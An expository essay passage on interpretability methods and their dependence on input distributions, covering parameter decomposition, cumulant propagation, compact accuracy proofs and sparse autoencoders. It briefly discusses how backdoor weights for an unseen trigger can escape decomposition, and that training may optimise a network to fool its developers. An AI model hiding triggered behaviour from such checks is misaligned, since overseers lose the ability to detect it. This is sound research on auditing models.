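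Most of the apparent successes in the dense models disappear on repeated testing. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, so sparse training seems to give some individual weights a stable role. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The true share of weights with a reliable rule may be higher, because the rules can't express meanings or anything that depends on a long stretch of text.

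All the samples come from the same kind of text, so the study doesn't show whether the rules would hold on a different distribution. For example, the rule that one of the AND unit's weights "matters when x1 is 1" would pass every test if the two bits were always equal, but it would be false if they were never both 1.

### Two halves of a data mixture

Suppose two teams decompose the same language model, one using only code and the other only novels. They will report different parts in use, since a part that closes angle brackets may never be important in a novel. The network could still have one definite set of mechanisms, with each team finding the ones used on its data. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future work could decompose a model on a subset of its data, which would take less compute, and they expect this to recover just the parts relevant to that subset.

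The teams might also divide the same weights differently in the copying layer. If one half of the data contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other only (1, 1) and (1, −1), each half favors a different split, and the two splits have no part in common. Adversarial ablation doesn't rule out either split, because each passes perfectly on the half that favors it. The unused part outputs exactly zero there, so an adversary can remove any amount of it without effect. On a mixture in which a proportion p of the inputs comes from the first half, the split by coordinate uses 2 − p parts on average and the other uses 1 + p. The split that uses fewer parts on average changes when p passes 1/2, even though the weights stay the same. Real networks have nonlinear steps that exclude many alternative splits, but these steps aren't guaranteed to exclude all but one.

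VPD doesn't return the same parts every time, even on identical data. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starts and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for the directions they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good sets of parts rather than a single correct one. Any comparison between decompositions made on different data, such as code and novels, would have to allow for this variation.

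However, the parts are far from arbitrary. When the researchers varied the number of parts available to VPD by a factor of eight, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more features whenever more were available. If VPD were merely cataloguing examples, it should have used more parts too. Robustness to ablation also lets explanations be combined. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one input and another set does so on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. The teams with code and novels couldn't combine their lists this way, because each list already adds up to all the weights, so the two together would add up to twice the weights.

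I think the disagreement shrinks if we separate two claims. One is that a given piece of the weights has no effect on a given input, which is a fact about the network however rarely that input occurs. The other is that a particular list of pieces is the most economical, which depends on how often the inputs occur. Adversarial ablation makes claims of the first kind much more trustworthy, but claims of the second kind still can't be settled from the weights alone.

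This matters most for backdoors. If the data never contain the trigger, the weights that respond to it never count as important. Unlike a filter on virtual weights, a decomposition doesn't delete them, because its parts and remainder add up to the whole network. But they can end up in the remainder, or scattered among parts that do other things, with nothing to show that they belong together. The adversary won't reveal them, because it controls only which parts are removed, not which text the model reads.

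## Average behaviour without running the network

An analysis of the weights that uses a stated input distribution gets its information about inputs from a formula, rather than from text run through the model, as parameter decomposition does.

### One neuron, several averages

Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(3x1 + 4x2), where each input follows the standard normal distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output depends on the distribution of the weighted sum z = 3x1 + 4x2. If the two inputs are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, then z is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and variance

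9 + 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 × ρ = 25 + 24ρ.

For a Gaussian with mean 0, the average of ReLU(z) is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the standard deviation.

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Standard deviation of z | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 1.99 |
| +1 | 7 | 2.79 |

This calculation doesn't run any input through the neuron, but it requires ρ, which the weights 3 and 4 don't contain. Given ρ, the formula is exact. If we sampled instead, with independent inputs, the average of 1,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.09, and each further correct digit would take 100 times as many runs.

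Even knowing the correlation between the inputs isn't always enough to calculate the average output. Suppose x2 equals x1 or −x1, depending on a fair coin flip. Each input is still standard normal, and their correlation is 0. But z is 7x1 half the time and −x1 the other half, so the average output is (2.79 + 0.40)/2, or about 1.60. The formula gives 1.99 because it assumes the inputs are jointly Gaussian, which is no longer true. The mean and variance of z are the same as for independent inputs, but its distribution has more values close to zero and more values far from it.

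### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Gaussian inputs to a deep network stop being Gaussian after the first ReLU, so a method for whole networks has to track the shape of the distribution. Wilson Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, do this with a technique called cumulant propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

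Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. Those of first order are the means, and those of second order are the variances and covariances. The general rule is that the average product of several variables equals a sum over all the ways of dividing them into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two variables there are two ways:

E[XY] = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

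Three variables can be split into groups in five ways, and κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for. In a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In the coin example, the fourth cumulant of z is 1,728 instead of 0. Including the first correction for it changes the estimate of the neuron's average from 1.99 to 1.76, which removes more than half of the error.

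Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the input distribution and updates them at each step of the network. Multiplication by a weight matrix W is the easy step because the update is exact. A mean vector μ becomes Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, which gives a variance of 25 + 24ρ for the neuron above. The update for third-order cumulants uses three copies of W, and so on for higher orders.

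The ReLU step needs an approximation. The version that tracks only means and covariances treats the values before the ReLU as Gaussian and, under that assumption, calculates the exact mean and variance of each neuron's output. For the covariance of two different neurons, it multiplies their covariance before the ReLU by each neuron's probability of being active. If both have mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU and their covariance is 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025, while the exact value is about 0.0258. The two differ because the rule keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance and leaves out the higher powers.

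This is why the method works best in wide networks, where the missing terms matter less. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256. But a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, doesn't shrink with width. For a neuron with variance 1, the same rule would give 0.25 instead of 0.34 in a network of any size. The method therefore handles variances separately, along with the higher cumulants in which one neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

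With the adjustments, tracking all cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K for networks of a fixed depth. Higher orders take more memory and time, because there are about n² covariances, n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order cumulants.

### Comparison with sampling

The main theorem compares the number of arithmetic operations this method needs with the number needed for Monte Carlo sampling, which means running random inputs and averaging the outputs. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation needs no more than this, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling, when ε² is at most about 1/n².

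The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and that the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as in a network before training. The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network, but the guarantee is for the squared error averaged over all such networks, so the error on a particular network can be larger. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. The theorem also treats the number of layers as fixed, so the constant factor can depend strongly on depth.

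In the experiments, which did use ReLU, the method's advantage over sampling shrank with depth. At a width of 256, the compact versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Each layer's approximation feeds into the next, and the measured error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about 16 when K is 4, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The theorem implies that the method would outperform sampling again at eight layers if the network were wide enough.

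A public contest has since tested deeper networks. In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the organisers invited any method for estimating the average output of random networks, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible method to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase with prizes used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A better deductive method for deep networks may exist, but no entrant in that first phase found one that clearly won.

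### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling is largest for outputs that very rarely occur. If an output has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives a mean squared error of about p/N. Always guessing 0, without running the network, gives a squared error of p². When p is below 1/N, p² is smaller than p/N, so sampling is less accurate than guessing 0.

To test their method on such outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation up to third order estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities fell to around one in 57 million.

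The calculation can do this because it follows the whole distribution of a value, including the part that samples don't reach. For the same reason, a wrong assumption about the inputs does the most damage for rare events. In the coin example, assuming independent inputs made the neuron's average about 25% too high. The same assumption gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that z exceeds 20, but the true chance is about one in 930, which is 34 times as high.

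Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks against such estimates. Training could then reduce the calculated probability of a dangerous response even if that response never occurs in the samples. In a small test, they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using calculated averages instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may arise because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and weights stop being random once training begins.

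### The matching sampling principle

The result for random networks is one case of a much broader conjecture, which Neyman and colleagues call the matching sampling principle in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The conjecture is that a deductive method, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. The method may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than those runs would typically give.

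They use "mechanistic" to mean "deductive", and have no formal definition of it. Informally, a mechanistic method must never assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, and the method then tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It may count those 100 inputs, so its new estimate is 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. A mechanistic method may choose inputs at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

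Neyman and colleagues argue that such a restricted method should keep up with sampling because any pattern strong enough to show up in samples must have a cause that can be written down. For example, in the circuit "(x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3)" on independent fair bits, each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the whole circuit is true. The correct value is 1/8, because both halves use x2. Sampling would soon reveal the error, but accounting for the shared bit corrects it without running the circuit.

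Other discrepancies have no such cause. A circuit with 100 input bits might depend on only the first ten, and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations instead of 50%. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The method can then use its time to try all 1,024 combinations, which does at least as well as drawing inputs at random.

Using structure can also make the probabilities of rare events much easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the catastrophe has a probability of one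 in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues closed it by giving the network a second input, called the context. The method has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context. The explanation can't depend on which context is chosen, so it has to help answer many questions about the same network.

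They don't expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would take them as input and return a number. If this worked, it would show that the weights, an explanation and a distribution are enough to predict average behaviour, but it wouldn't give anyone the kind of understanding that Elhage and colleagues had of their one-layer transformers.

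The evidence so far comes mostly from problems without learned parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers random networks, as well as the number of solutions to a random 3-SAT puzzle and two other mathematical quantities.

A stronger conjecture, meant to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with something precise, has failed. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic method always does slightly better than sampling, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the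 conjecture that counts how many values a method looks up, and it makes the version that counts computing time very likely false.

The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires a method to do as well as sampling, but it rules out one way of stating that principle formally. Another weakness of the proposed test is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often pass it even though they generalise from samples.

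### Trained networks

An untrained network does nothing useful, so the value of this work depends on whether it extends to trained ones. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and following how training changes them is the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

The approximations in cumulant propagation are good when the contributions of many neurons are unrelated, but training selects weights for their combined effect, which can create the relations that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center has studied a network whose first layer is random and very wide and whose second layer is trained. *Competing with sampling* says cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even in this case, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. The proposed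 replacement uses tables of coefficients that a second algorithm would collect during training. At the end of 2025 the researchers had made substantial progress on this case but hadn't solved it.

Later tests used fully trained but very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The networks Hilton's group studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the researcher's task is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights.

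| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy of the network | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores has the form a0x0 − a1x1, with different positive coefficients in different wedges of the plane. The network is right when this difference has the same sign as x0 − x1. In most wedges the coefficients guarantee this. The other two wedges contain the line x0 = x1, and there a0 and a1 agree only to about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in two thin slivers next to the line. Together the slivers take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full circle, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.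 Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have required tens of thousands of samples.

The last step uses the input distribution. Independent Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the share of the circle equals the probability of a mistake. On pairs of numbers that differ by less than one part in 2,048, the same network would be wrong about half the time.

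The analysis of the smallest network checks each wedge separately. The number of such regions grows exponentially with depth, so for the 32-parameter network the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Neither approach was practical for the 432-parameter network. They worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for example, holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't explain the dense connections of most of the other neurons, and they couldn't control the errors left by their approximations. According to *AlgZoo*, an estimate for this network that matched sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

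The network has only 432 parameters, fewer than a single row of many weight matrices in a language model, and running it on a few thousand random inputs gives its accuracy to within a percentage point. Yet partial knowledge of its mechanism, which was enough to design a better network, was not enough to calculate that accuracy.

In earlier work, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained transformer language models, using formulas for how likely each input was. One kind of method fitted a simple distribution to recorded activations and extrapolated it to the rare output. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that methods using the network's internals beat naive sampling, but searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better still. Fitting the distributions required running inputs through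 the model, so this kind of method did not rely on the weights and an input formula alone.

Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will probably require the training trajectory, the record of how the weights changed. Michael Winer gives a reason in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program, including a network, so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Someone who watched the training, however, could have noted each piece of structure as it appeared. This plan therefore needs the distribution of inputs and the network's training history as well as the weights. Winer acknowledges that his group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate, and writes that continued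 failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Inputs known only through examples

There is a formula for the inputs in board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments, but only examples of the questions people ask a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

A partial remedy is to describe the inputs with a second network, such as an image generator that turns random noise into pictures of animals. The generator and a classifier together form a single network, whose input is noise whose distribution has a simple formula. But the generator's weights come from example pictures, and the answer applies to the pictures it generates, which may differ from those the classifier will receive.

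Winer accepts that some facts must be observed rather than deduced, such as how often people ask for help with homework or advice about relationships. He proposes to learn about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network deductively. He treats the two differently because training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way.

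The neuron from the beginning shows how this could work. Suppose its two inputs are independent, but we don't know their correlation and have only 1,000 recorded pairs. Averaging x1x2 over the pairs gives the correlation to within about 0.03, and putting that into the formula gives the neuron's average output to within about 0.03 as well. Running the same pairs through the neuron and averaging its outputs gives that average only to within 0.09.

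That gain depends on the inputs being jointly Gaussian. If the pairs come from the coin example, their correlation is 0 and the formula gives about 1.99, however many pairs we collect. Running the pairs through the neuron gives answers that approach the correct 1.60. Sampling is slower, but it needs no assumption about the form of the distribution. Winer expects that a deductive method can improve on sampling only if it assumes something about that form, and he says his group has spent very little time on the problem.

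### Proofs of accuracy

All these estimates can be wrong without any warning. One line of research avoids this by proving bounds on a network's accuracy from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layer. The bounds assume that every possible input sequence is equally likely.

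An input is a sequence of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But this proof requires no understanding of the network, and each additional number in the sequence makes it 64 times as long.

A shorter proof uses facts about the mechanism. The attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and raises the output score of whatever it attends to. The proof can therefore group the sequences by their largest number, their last number and the closest competitor to the largest, which gives at most 64³ groups, about 260,000. For each group, it checks only the worst case, in which the smaller numbers take as much attention as possible. If the network gives the right answer in that case, it gives the right answer for the whole group. Still shorter proofs replace the table of attention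 scores with a simple rule, roughly "the larger the number, the higher the score", and then bound how far the real table departs from it.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and required more understanding, in the sense that they left fewer of the network's numbers to check one by one. The same short proof gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention tables were closer to the simple rule. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound together measure the quality of an explanation, because a short proof with a tight bound needs a description of the mechanism that is both simple and accurate.

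These proofs use the input distribution only to weight each sequence in the final average. Most of the work is showing that the network answers certain sequences correctly, which is true however often they occur. If a proof covers 90% of all sequences, the guaranteed accuracy is 90% when all are equally likely, and 0% on data that consists entirely of the remaining tenth. The bound can be recalculated for a new distribution without repeating the rest of the proof. Cumulant propagation uses the distribution in every layer, so it must be rerun from the start.

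The main obstacle was noise in the weights. After the simple rule has accounted for most of an attention table, many small errors remain, with no apparent pattern. Suppose 64 such errors each have a size of 0.1 and random signs. Their sum is typically around 0.8, because most of them cancel. A proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for 6.4, the total if all the signs agree. The attention table is also a product of several matrices, so the overestimates multiply. If three matrices each have a bound eight times too large, the bound on their product is 512 times too large. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of structureless errors as a key challenge for the approach. Checking every error individually would avoid it but make the proof long again.

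A heuristic estimate handles the same noise by presuming that the errors are independent unless someone points out a relation between them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give an example from number theory. Near e^N, with N equal to a billion, about one number in a billion is prime. A stretch of a trillion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes, and one can be quite confident that it contains between 500 and 2,000, although a proof may be out of reach. For the 64 errors, the same presumption gives 0.8 instead of 6.4. Unlike the primes, the small errors in a trained network were all adjusted together during training, so they could be related. An estimate that presumes independence would miss such a relation, but a proof would not.

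Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a transformer that adds numbers on a clock face. They found that its MLP layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the whole layer's error without checking every input, in time proportional to its number of parameters. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. They turned their explanation of these networks into a proof that bounds accuracy and is faster than trying every input. For many of the networks, the bound was close to the true accuracy, while explanations from earlier work gave no useful bound. However, the networks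 in both papers have few enough possible inputs that a computer can also try every one.

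## What explanations built on samples miss

When a network has too many possible inputs to test them all, researchers usually base their explanations on a sample. An explanation may fit that sample but fail on other inputs. It may also fit every input but still describe the data more than the network.

### One neuron, three meanings

A well-known example of an explanation that fits only its sample comes from BERT, a language model released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT's last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model, then read the ten sentences from a collection that most activated a given neuron.

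Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to events introduced by a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Among sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader who saw the results from only one of these sources would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

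Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets containing the sentences furthest along a random direction in activation space. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

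Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along the same direction in another collection have something else in common.

Some relationships between neurons and tokens held in all four collections. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-token pairs within a single collection, but of only 1.9% in all four. That is still more than the 0.5% expected if the collections were unrelated.

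The weights could reveal roles that a sample misses. For example, a neuron might compute x1 + x2, where x1 is 1 if a sentence asks about a song and x2 is 1 if it starts with a date. The neuron looks like a song detector if no sentence in the sample starts with a date, and like a date detector if none asks about a song. Its weights, 1 and 1, show both roles to a reader who knows what x1 and x2 stand for, but nobody had such names for the inputs to neuron 221.

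### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

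Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers recorded the vectors from which this layer computes its attention scores as the network processed 1,000 training sequences, then simplified the network by keeping as few as four directions in those vectors. On new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

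On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original network was correct about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original closed correctly. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail on those brackets too.

Another simplification, which used no data, made the layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original on new arrangements, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which pays some attention to the wrong brackets. The simplification was therefore unfaithful even though it used no data, and only unusual inputs revealed the difference.

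Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer models trained on Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no such gap for deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

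### Features from different text

Sparse autoencoders depend on a sample more directly, because researchers fit all their parameters to recorded activations. An autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z1, z2, …, most of them 0. It then rebuilds x as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its activation. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector, the standard training loss, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is

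E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + …)].

The first term is the error, the second keeps most activations at 0, and λ sets the balance between them. E is an average over the text the researchers chose, so the benefit of a feature depends on how often it is needed in that text.

Suppose an autoencoder has room for only one of two features. The first, for refusing a request, lowers the error by 10 whenever it is active, and the second lowers it by 0.1. In web text, the refusal feature might be active on one token in a million, which lowers the average error by 0.00001. The second feature is active on one token in a hundred and lowers the average by 0.001, so the autoencoder should learn that one. If the autoencoder is instead trained on chat logs run through the same network, where refusals might involve one token in a thousand, the refusal feature lowers the average by 0.01 and the autoencoder should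 learn it instead.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the same layer. One was trained on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Each explained about 81% of the variance in the activations on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other kind.

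The gap was much larger for one direction that matters for safety, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Earlier researchers had found that this direction is closely connected with the model's refusals. One feature from the chat autoencoder reproduced the direction at least as well as 32 features from the web autoencoder.

Kissane and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version from before chat training. A base-model autoencoder trained on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model autoencoder trained on web text. For this purpose, the choice of text mattered more than the choice between the base and chat models. The evidence is limited to one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model version and text.

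*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post on GPT-2 small, compares the effect of the training text with that of other choices. The table gives the share of features in one autoencoder that had a close match in another.

| Difference between the two autoencoders | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Simple children's stories or varied web text (RedPajama) | 6% |
| Simple children's stories or web pages (OpenWebText) | 15% |
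| Two collections of web pages (OpenWebText and RedPajama) | 24% |
| Two broad mixtures (the Pile and RedPajama) | 29% |
| Only the random starting point | about 55% |

These figures may be somewhat too high, because several features in one autoencoder could match the same feature in the other. The ranking is still informative, since even switching between two broad mixtures of text changed the features more than a new random start did.

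Some researchers use this dependence deliberately. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) recommends training autoencoders on a single domain, and reports that those trained on medical text found more specific and interpretable features than general-purpose ones did. But a feature that works in one domain may not work in another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that these transferred inconsistently to other domains.

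### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If text can matter more than the choice between two related networks, an autoencoder might find sensible features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each one with its untrained starting version, and with copies in which random numbers of the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights.

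The researchers fitted autoencoders to activations from all versions of each model, trained and random, using 100 million tokens of text. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder and used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. For the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the explanations for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one.

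A further control assigned a new random vector to every occurrence of a token. The word "dog" then had a different vector each time it appeared, so the activations no longer carried consistent information about the text. The scores fell nearly to chance. The good scores in the random networks therefore depended on regularities in the text, which the random weights had preserved.

It is easy to see why they survive in a linear layer. If the input is x = z1d1 + z2d2 + …, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

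Wx = z1(Wd1) + z2(Wd2) + ….

The directions change, but the activations z1, z2, … stay the same. If the first feature was active on French text before the layer, an autoencoder may find a feature that is active on French text after it, whatever the weights are. A random ReLU network preserves this structure less exactly, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues it sometimes made activations look even sparser. They leave open whether their results come from the preserved structure or the added sparsity.

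The autoencoder's description of a random network can be true. The direction Wd1 carries the information that the text is French, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise French.

Critics replied that the test was too easy. In a random network, many features respond to just one token, and "active on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and check. For example, one feature in the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "trainers". Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers build more abstract features. In random models, it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had a clear group of features that both responded to many different tokens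 and had accurate explanations.

The scores do sometimes separate trained weights from random ones. They did in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a random network as a control for their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models than in large ones. They argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

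Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, explanations of this version's features scored 0.88, almost the same as the 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can still change a direction substantially within 37 degrees.

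A stricter version kept the directions completely fixed. In one type of autoencoder, this reduced the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions helped to reconstruct the activations. But another test measures how well the best single feature recognises a concept, such as the topic of a news story. On that test, an autoencoder with fixed directions and an ordinary one both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the directions belong to the network.

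Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that part of the problem was text unlike anything the model had learned to handle. They prompted a language model with only the start-of-text marker and trained autoencoders on the text it generated. This method needs no outside dataset, but it still requires running inputs through the network.

The results were mixed. On Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different random starts shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, compared with 13–22% when trained on three collections of instructions. But on five other models, autoencoders trained on the Pile shared slightly more features than those trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues also counted features that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of seven models, they found fewer of these when the autoencoders were trained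 on the model's own text. Such features are suspicious, but a low count doesn't show that the other features came from training.

### Inputs generated from the weights

Feature visualization starts with an image of random noise, rather than a sample of images, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen neuron. The result depends on the weights, but also on which images the search allows.

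A neuron might compute 3x1 − 4x2 from two neighbouring pixels, where 0 is grey, positive values are lighter and negative values are darker. Its activation can grow without limit unless the pixel values are limited. If x1² + x2² can be at most 1, the image that activates it most is (0.6, −0.8), a sharp edge between light and dark, with an activation of 5. In photographs, though, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the search allows only equal pixels, the best image is about (−0.71, −0.71), a plain dark patch with an activation of 0.71. The same weights could therefore be read as an edge detector or a detector of dark areas, depending on which images the search allows.

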